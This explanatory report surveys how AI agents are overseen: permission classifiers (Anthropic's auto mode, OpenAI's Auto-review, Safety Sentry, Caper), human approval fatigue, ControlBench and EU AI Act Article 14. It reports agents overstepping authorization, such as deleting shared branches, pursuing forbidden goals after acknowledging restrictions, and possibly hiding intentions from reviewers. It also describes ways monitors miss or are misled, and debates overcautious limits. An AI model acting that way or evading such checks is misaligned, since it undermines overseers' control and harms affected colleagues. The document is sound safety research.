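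The shortage of attention also makes it harder to supervise agents by watching them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein cites the study's estimates of how long a person would need, at 250 words a minute, to read everything their agents produce in a week: 12 hours for marketing and communications staff, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineers and researchers. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through less than a tenth of the output. To catch a bad action in the rest, the engineer would need a summary or an alert that pointed to it in time.

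## Having a second model decide which actions need a person

A second model can check every action an agent proposes, however many agents are running, without getting tired. If it could reliably pick out the few doubtful actions, people could focus on those. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6*, adds that a rare prompt is informative because it appears only when a check has flagged the action. He expects some people to click yes anyway.

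Keeping the reviewer separate from the agent also has advantages. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex. They argue that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat approval prompts as obstacles. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run, and developers can test and improve it independently.

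Without a second model, actions may not get careful human review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and in those sessions any working reviewer is an improvement.

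### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves actions one by one. In auto mode, an action classifier reviews them instead, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) sorts actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user's own narrow rules allow | Runs them |
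| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | Runs them, since the user can review the changes later through version control |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder | Sends them to the classifier first |

Some users have rules that allow any command starting with "python", and such a command can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends these rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

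The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that generates a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. An action runs if the filter allows it. If the filter flags it, the model receives the same prompt again, with the final instruction changed to tell it to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower check rarely runs.

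The classifier's prompt contains the user's messages and the agent's actions. The harness removes the agent's explanations because they could be persuasive but false, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action. It also removes the results of the actions, since a file or web page could contain misleading instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, which are meant to help but go beyond what the user authorized, when the prompt included the explanations and results. When the prompt contained only the actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

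This design withholds useful facts from the classifier as well as persuasion. On the shared drive, the classifier would receive the request to free 200 GB and the commands to list folders, move one and empty the bin. It would not receive the list of colleagues' files in the bin, so it would have to classify the command to empty the bin without information about which files that would permanently delete.

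The classifier's instructions set out an order for judging an action:

1. Check it against more than twenty block rules. These cover irreversible loss, sending data outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work.
2. Check for an exception. The default exceptions are narrow, such as installing software packages that the project already lists.
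3. Check whether the user authorized this particular action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized unless the user's messages cover it.

In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. By the same reasoning, a request to "free 200 GB" doesn't authorize an agent to empty a bin shared with colleagues.

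The test of intent is harder to apply when an agent delegates work. A subagent receives the main agent's instructions where the user's message would normally be, so its whole task looks authorized. The classifier therefore checks the instructions when the main agent hands them over, and checks the subagent's actions again before its results go back.

When the classifier blocks an action, the harness gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way instead of working around the block. The agent can then continue, so a mistaken block usually requires only one retry. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If there is no user interface, it ends the process instead.

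### What the March 2026 tests found

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage only reviews actions the filter has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the filter missed. It let through about 95% of the filter's false alarms, along with about 11% of the overeager actions the filter had correctly flagged.

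The 17% figure corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases. With $\hat p = 9/52$, $n = 52$ and $z = 1.96$, a standard 95% interval for the true rate (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

which runs from about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs. The interval also covers only the uncertainty from the small sample. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing, and the classifier may find those harder or easier.

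Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous.

| Review | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions let through | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | No blocks |
| Fast filter alone | 849 | 0.7 | 1% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 40 | 1.7 | 17% |

Given the interval above, the full system could let through between 0.9 and 3 of the 10 dangerous actions. Dangerous actions are so rare in this example that five out of six blocks are mistakes, even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

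The filter alone would stop about one more dangerous action than the full system, but it would also block about 810 more harmless ones. If each of those blocks led only to a retry, the filter alone would be the better choice whenever a dangerous action did more than about 780 times as much damage as a needless retry, which is easily true of deleting a company's database. But repeated blocks also interrupt the user. In a run of 250 harmless actions, the filter alone would block about 21, enough to reach the limit of 20 and bring the user back, while the full system would block one.

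Anthropic considers auto mode's 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run an agent with no checks. It calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and advises against using it to replace careful review of critical systems.

### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that auto mode began as a research preview for Team plan customers. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would extend beyond coding the following week, becoming the default in most Claude apps on the same plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), in corrections dated 12 November, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Sessions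 run from scripts still start in manual mode.

Anthropic had changed the classifier by then. It should now never approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets outside, even if the user asks for them. The user has to leave auto mode or run such an action by hand. The classifier also receives the project's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work, so it can consider what would be lost. This partly reverses the original choice to show it only messages and actions.

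The extra context seems to have helped. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier on synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. On a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% can't replace the 17% for overeager actions.

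Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model scored them for harm and for how clearly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The difference is encouraging, but people chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode would lower that mode's percentage even if the number of harmful sessions stayed the same.

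### Safety Sentry's adjustable threshold

Auto mode's classifier can only allow or block. Chen, Hu and Wang argue in *SAFETY SENTRY* (July 2026) that this confuses actions that nobody should allow with actions that are fine if the user wants them. Their guard can choose to execute the action, ask the user or refuse. Unlike auto mode's classifier, it also receives the results of earlier actions, and it can receive a short note about the user's preferences.

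Safety Sentry gives each option a probability, $p_E$, $p_A$ and $p_R$. It refuses if refusal is the most likely option. Otherwise, it compares the first two:

$$q_E = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A}$$

It executes the action if $q_E$ is at least a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise asks the user. Suppose the probabilities are 0.63, 0.27 and 0.10, so $q_E = 0.70$. It would then execute the action at $\tau = 0.68$ and ask the user at $\tau = 0.78$. The operator can change $\tau$ without retraining the model, and no setting of $\tau$ can turn a refusal into permission.

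To train the guard, Chen, Hu and Wang had an agent carry out tasks on working copies of office software, including a ticketing system, a password manager and a medical records system. They added cases from five existing benchmarks, bringing the total to 9,203 proposed actions. Two language models labelled each action using 14 written criteria. For example, the criteria call for a question when an action matches several possible targets and for refusal when it would steal credentials. The researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set, with 92% agreement. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 7,767 of the cases and tested it on the rest.

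| Guard | Correct decisions | Refused when it should | Asked when it should act | Acted when it should ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 92.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 82.1% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 52.0% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 52.0% | 56.1% | 23.0% | 47.0% |

Training clearly taught the small model to apply these criteria. It is less clear that it has better judgement than the larger models, which were not trained on the labels and may simply use a different cutoff between acting and asking. Chen, Hu and Wang chose the threshold $\tau = 0.68$ using the test results, but accuracy was almost the same in a repeat with a threshold chosen on separate data.

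The advantage was smaller on an email system that the researchers had kept out of training. Safety Sentry was right on 85.4% of 198 actions and Claude Opus 4.7 on 80.8%, a difference of nine actions. At the same threshold, Safety Sentry's rate of needless questions rose from 5% to 16% on this system, so an operator can't assume that a given $\tau$ will produce the same rate of questions in new software. Depending on which model and harness proposed the actions, the guard let the agent act without asking in 5.5% to 14.7% of the cases that called for a question.

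The guard also responded to notes about the user. In pairs of cases where a note changed the correct decision, the guard was right 88.4% of the time without the note and 87.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. A user who wants confirmation before any deletion could therefore say so in words, and $\tau$ would set the general level of caution. Contradictory or outdated notes caused more errors.

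Chen, Hu and Wang found that the threshold with the fewest combined errors was 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for the ticketing system. They interpret this as riskier services ending up with more cautious thresholds. But the calculation weights needless and missed questions equally, so, like Ask-F1, it doesn't account for the stakes. The password manager's threshold may be higher only because the guard was overconfident about actions there. With three services, the order of the thresholds would match the order of risk by chance one time in six.

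An operator would also want to weigh the two errors by how often each can occur. Only 38% of the test actions were ones the agent should simply take, whereas nearly all actions in ordinary work are. Even a 5% rate of needless questions could therefore bring back the false alarms that lead people to approve by habit. The operator could lower $\tau$ to get fewer questions, but the guard would miss more of the actions that need a person. Chen, Hu and Wang acknowledge that people must set the threshold by judgement, perhaps with some trial and error. The check also adds 1.57 seconds to each step, which takes the agent itself 3.75 seconds.

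### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI aims to let its own developers move quickly on low-risk actions and to make higher-risk ones explicit. Codex separates the two mainly with a sandbox. The agent can act freely within the folders and network limits the user has set, and it needs approval to go beyond them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode that sends approval requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user, without changing the limits.

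OpenAI's reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant actions and their results, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. This gives it much of the information that Anthropic originally removed. On the shared drive, OpenAI's reviewer could find out whose files were in the bin, but it would also read any justification the agent gave. No published test compares the two designs on the same actions.

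Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted someone. With Auto-review, only three did.

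After a denial, the agent must find a safer alternative or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the current turn. The user can override a denial, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer takes the override into account when it checks the retry, but it can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that type of denial.

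In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. The 9.7% miss rate doesn't show that Auto-review is safer than auto mode, because OpenAI invented its cases and Anthropic collected its 52 from real sessions. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. This measures agreement with users, and Trębacz and colleagues say that users approve some commands without understanding the consequences. If some of the approvals in this test were mistakes, a reviewer that denied those requests would score lower.

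Auto-review never checks actions inside the sandbox. If the user had made the whole shared drive writable so the agent could move folders, the agent might be able to empty the bin without review. OpenAI advises users to set good sandbox limits first and to avoid broad rules such as allowing every "python" command. Trębacz and colleagues add that human and automated testers have misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that an agent hiding its intentions could send the reviewer a request that looks harmless.

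### Asking people only about the risky actions

An automated check could also help people make better decisions by interrupting them only when something is wrong. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 450 people. Each had an agent that spoke for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. The researchers randomly assigned people to approve every message, approve only messages that a detector flagged as containing sensitive information, or watch without being able to intervene. They also varied how much personal information the agent could use.

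People who approved only the flagged messages felt more in control, trusted the agent more and worried less about privacy than those who approved everything. Of the first group, 68% correctly recognised whether the agent had leaked sensitive information, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who only watched.

The detector raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages, but it missed 61 of the roughly 377 that contained sensitive information. When the agent asked for approval only on flagged messages, it sent the missed ones without asking. The main results held up when Zhang and colleagues excluded everyone who had encountered a detector error.

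The evidence on how people felt is stronger than the evidence on what they noticed. With about 150 people at each level of autonomy, a six-point difference is barely more than one standard error and could easily be chance. Sessions lasted only 12 to 15 minutes, including the surveys, so they can't show what happens after weeks of approvals. Feeling more in control while making fewer decisions could be a problem if the detector misses a leak, though people who experienced missed warnings reported less trust.

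### Mistaken consent, hidden effects and vendors' own tests

Deciding what the user has agreed to may be the hardest part of a reviewer's job. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, the user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In others, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

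One partial remedy is to block some actions whatever the user has said, as Anthropic later did for sending out secrets, so that mistakes about consent don't matter for those actions. Other actions, such as deleting files, can't always be blocked because users often want them. Safety Sentry's option to ask suits these cases better, since the user can say what they meant, but the guard still has to detect that the consent is doubtful.

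A reviewer can also misjudge an action because the command doesn't show what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which usually removes temporary files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so in some projects it can delete the source code. Their alternative, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network disabled, and gives a model a report of what changed. If the model objects, Caper restores the saved copy.

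On 682 programming tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six existing systems, including auto mode. On 102 tasks where a tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, the rates were 7.8% with Caper and at least 35.3% with the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. This is independent evidence that observing an action's effects helps, but it doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it, because Wu, Chen and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier. The method also works only where software can contain and undo the effects. For example, it could empty the bin on a copied drive to find out whether colleagues' files would be deleted, but it couldn't test an email by sending it.

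Most of the evidence for auto mode and Auto-review comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic hired outside testers and published its 17% miss rate, and OpenAI has released its reviewer's code for others to test. These steps don't fully remove the concern about bias, because the companies still decided which tests to run and report on their own products.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison (2026) points out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that a reviewer's mistake would matter less. Anthropic also says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes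 to critical systems.

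## Limiting what agents may do because human oversight wears out

Anthropic advises having people review high-stakes changes, which depends on their still being able to review well after months of working with agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this ability fades as people use agents. If they are right, approval prompts, plan editors and stop buttons become less useful the more people rely on agents. One response is to redesign the overseer's job so that people stay able to do it. Another is to limit what agents may do, so that less depends on someone noticing a bad action.

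### Why overseeing might wear out the overseer

The argument extends a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge on the "irony of automation". The more a system can do by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. For agents, the argument has six steps:

1. People have to supervise agents while they run. Testers can't list every sequence of actions in advance, and a check of the final output misses some errors.
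2. The job already overloads people. Users pursue their own goals while judging plans, reasoning and tool calls that appear faster than they can read. Under that load they judge quickly and tend to accept what the machine suggests, which researchers call automation bias.
3. Attention fades. When an agent rarely needs correcting, the user becomes a passive observer and loses track of what it is doing.
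4. Skill fades too. People who delegate a task stop practising it, and beginners may never learn it well enough to recognise a mistake.
5. Poor oversight can make agents harder to oversee. This happens if developers train agents on users' approvals and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly.
6. Developers and deployers (the organisations that use the agents) should therefore give overseers' needs the same priority as agents' capability.

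The first five steps are empirical claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. As evidence of overload, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Much of the evidence on skill comes from other uses of AI. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call this initial evidence, and writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent.

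The loss of skill comes from delegating the work, although they attribute it to oversight in their summary, "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who let the agent run unwatched would get no more practice than someone who watched it. A break can restore an overseer's attention, but overseers can keep up their skill only by doing the task themselves.

To see how the training loop in step 5 could work, suppose that one plan in five has a flaw. When the agent presents its plans in detail, users find every flaw and approve 80% of the plans. When it presents short, confident summaries, they find half the flaws and approve 90%. Training that rewards approval will favour the summaries, although the plans are no better. The loop is only a possibility, and developers could break it by checking approvals against an independent measure of quality.

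### Keeping people able to oversee

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose measures for developers to build into agents and for deployers to adopt at work, rather than asking for a ban on autonomy.

| Mainly for | Kind of measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Deliberate friction | The user records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or states what an approval rests on |
| Developers | Choosing what needs a decision | The agent shows a finished batch of related changes together, and fixed limits reserve some actions for people |
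| Developers | Monitoring the overseer | The software plants known errors, or tracks whether reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same |
| Deployers | Training and practice | Staff regularly do the task without AI and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping |
| Deployers | Workload | Staff take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs in shifts |
| Deployers | Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise, don't benefit from approving, and have no targets for output |

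Most of these ideas come from earlier research on automation, and the paper leaves it to others to test them on agents. Monitoring may be the hardest to get right. Faster reviews could mean that the user is tired or that the agent has improved. Planted errors can show which is true, but only if there are many of them. If a reviewer catches 7 out of 10 planted errors, a standard 95% interval for the true catch rate runs from about 40% to 89%. The harness also has to stop a planted action from running if the user approves it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

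People may also adapt to agents, just as they learned when to trust search engines. The paper responds that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent needs the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. It also argues that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but only studies that follow users over time could show whether it happens.

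### The case against full autonomy

Two of the same researchers had earlier argued for a firm limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The paper ranks systems by how much the model controls. The shared-drive examples in the table are illustrations that don't come from the paper.

| Level | What the model controls | On the shared drive |
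|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Summarises the usage report |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | Decides whether a cleanup script should run |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Picks a folder for the program to move |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Lists, moves and deletes until space is free |
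| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own deletion program |

The paper considers how greater autonomy would affect 14 values. Some effects are mixed. For example, a more autonomous agent can save more time, but people may then spend longer tracing its errors. The researchers expect the risks to privacy, safety and security to grow. They oppose letting agents write and run new code. If an agent lacks this ability, developers control which code it can use and can block it from contacting outsiders. If it has the ability, it could create security holes that nobody foresaw. The researchers find no clear benefit from allowing agents to write and run new code, and many foreseeable harms.

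The researchers reached this conclusion by reasoning from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They did not measure how much harm systems cause at each level of autonomy, so their empirical claim that risk rises with autonomy remains largely untested. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems, but a user who sees only what the agent reports has nothing to compare it with.

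The paper is also inconsistent about where the limit lies. Its table puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would include ordinary coding agents such as Codex. Its text defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to a sandbox. The second definition is more practical, but a limit based on either would not have saved the files in the bin, because the agent on the shared drive only chose among three existing tools.

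Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous agents because people keep some control over them, but the 2026 paper gives reasons to expect that control to weaken. If both are right, limits that work when nobody is watching, such as an account without permission to empty the bin, are safer than approval prompts, which depend on the user's attention.

### Controllability as a design requirement

These limits have to hold whatever the model generates. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should design for this directly instead of relying on training to make models behave well. They call a system controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it runs, and if it stays useful when no such signal is active. They want evaluations to report whether people can stop, override, redirect, constrain and audit a system. The table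 lists the five properties they require, with a possible test of each on the shared drive.

| Property | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Higher-priority rules override the task | Forbid permanent deletion, then ask for 200 GB of free space |
| Interruptibility | A stop also ends other routes to the same goal | Stop the agent after the move and check that no later command runs |
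| Runtime enforceability | The system blocks forbidden actions during use | Make the model request the deletion and check that it fails |
| Persistence | The restriction lasts through a long run | Repeat the test after the harness condenses the conversation |
| Auditability | Logs allow people to inspect control decisions | Work out from the log who stopped the run and what the agent had already done |

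The proposed design puts a control layer between the model and its tools. This layer turns policies into enforceable conditions, monitors the run, and can block, redirect, pause or end it. Sandboxes and permissions already do part of this job.

Li, Feng and Sun built ControlBench, a set of 900 high-risk tasks, to show that current safeguards fall short. Each task pairs a goal with a restriction, and the agent fails if it keeps pursuing the restricted goal. They tested GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw, an agent harness, with and without two kinds of safety add-on.

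| Setup | Failures, all tasks | Failures, gathering information about internal systems | Failures, keeping unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw alone | 63% | 93% | 75% |
| With SafeSkills | 58% | 90% | 71% |
| With AutoSkills | 59% | 91% | 72% |

The add-ons barely helped. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction or added a warning, then pursued the forbidden goal another way. This is good evidence that written restrictions don't reliably limit what agents do.

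The results are weaker evidence for the proposed design, because none of the three setups included the new control layer, which the researchers call a design target. They also generated the tasks with techniques for tricking models into harmful work, so the failure rates don't predict what happens when an ordinary user tells an agent to stop. And because every task was high-risk, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score, even though the definition also requires the system to stay useful.

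### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can fall into this class. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. It can also have a use listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, these uses include critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* explains that a system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk.

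These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Lawmakers set these later dates in 2026.

The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider, which supplies the system, must build in suitable measures, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

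- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state

If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

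Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't limit how autonomous a system may be or require human approval for every action. It only requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. This leaves room for sensible designs, but it also relies on the human abilities that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi expect to decline. Being aware of automation bias doesn't make a person immune to it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

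It is also unclear how a provider would prove that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that defining when oversight is "effective" remains a challenge. Technical standards could help, but only the one on quality management had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

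### What the law leaves open for general-purpose agents

The AI Act does not define an AI agent, as ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) notes. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* says that the rules for AI systems also apply to agents, but only agents classified as high-risk have to meet the high-risk duties.

An agent sold only for tidying shared drives would probably fall outside it. A general-purpose agent is harder to classify, because the same product could tidy a drive or screen job applicants. Under the draft guidelines, such an agent counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes those uses. If the provider properly excludes recruitment but an employer adapts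 the agent for it anyway, the employer can take on the provider's duties.

Under draft guidelines for the EU AI Act, an AI system can still count as high-risk if its work is split among several agents or a person is involved. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that agents feeding information to a decision-making system count together with it as one system. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that human involvement doesn't affect the classification. The guidelines are still a draft, and the final version won't be binding.

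Article 14 also doesn't say what a "safe state" is for an agent halfway through a job. Stopping a conveyor belt usually leaves it safe, but stopping an agent after it moves a folder but before it updates the links may leave colleagues unable to find their files. The article doesn't require every action to be reversible either, so overseers may not always be able to use their power to reverse an output.

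### What strict limits cost

Limits can stop useful work as well as accidents. Li, Feng and Sun accept that stronger control may block too much, cause needless refusals and interrupt people unnecessarily. They argue that these drawbacks are justified in high-risk settings, while flexibility may be reasonable elsewhere. The size of each drawback is an empirical question, but how much lost work is acceptable to prevent one serious accident is a value judgement.

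Users may also switch off a limit that gets in their way. Suppose a strict limit prevents 95% of serious accidents for people who keep it on, and a looser one prevents 80% and nobody switches it off. If a share $q$ of users disables the strict limit, it is better overall only when

$$0.95(1-q) > 0.80, \quad\text{or}\quad q < 16\%$$

If a quarter of users disable the strict limit, it prevents only 71% of accidents. It prevents even fewer if those users also do the riskiest work.

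A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without permission prompts, which makes the objection plausible. But those prompts interrupt people all the time, and users might not go to the same trouble to escape a limit they rarely notice. On the shared drive, an agent that isn't allowed to empty the bin could still do the rest of its work and then ask a person to empty it. A similar ban would stop much of the work of an agent that publishes software many times a day, and its users would have more reason to get around it.

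Who can remove the limit also matters. The person who wants more space on the drive gains from a quick deletion, while colleagues lose their files. An IT department that controls the agent's account can weigh both interests and keep the limit in place. But this hinders people who need the agent to do more, and some of them may turn to a tool the department doesn't control.

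## Do people notice the actions that need stopping?

Approval prompts, plan editors and stop buttons protect a user only if the user recognises a bad action in time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi expect people to get worse at this as they rely on agents, but people may not be very good at it to begin with. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 have measured how well people do it, and most of the results are discouraging.

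### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest study is an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode's action classifier.

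The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier alone stopped 800, and the testers alone stopped 6. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A system that stopped a command whenever either the classifier or the person objected would have caught 943, or 89.6%, six more than the classifier alone. People refused 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those missed commands instead of 6. Commands that look routine to the classifier probably look routine to people too.

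The figure of 943 depends on people behaving the same way with a classifier in place. They might read less carefully if they knew it had already checked the command, or more carefully if prompts became rare. The experiment tested neither possibility.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. At least some of this fall is probably approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading after many prompts. Some of it may instead reflect which testers reach 50 prompts, because those who approve everything unread get through prompts faster, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Suppose half the testers read their prompts and refuse 34% of dangerous commands, while the other half refuse none, for an average of 17%. The average could then fall to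 5% without any tester changing, but only if readers made up just 15% of those who reach 50 prompts, which is probably too lopsided a mix to explain the whole fall.

Testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue is not the main problem. If a system asked rarely enough to keep people fresh, they might still catch only 17% of dangerous commands.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people who assume an environment is disposable may approve commands they would refuse at work. People who know they are being evaluated, however, may take more care than usual. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for either side of the experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic also designed the test and sells the product that performed better in it.

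These limits make the exact percentages doubtful, but only a large error would reverse the result. People with real work at stake would need to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did just to match the classifier.

### What users approve and reject at work

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of action prompts, which suggests that they engage more with plans. But plans also give users more to disagree with, and a user may reject one just because they prefer another approach. Neither figure comes with a count of the plans or actions that deserved rejection.

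Many actions never produce a permission prompt. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

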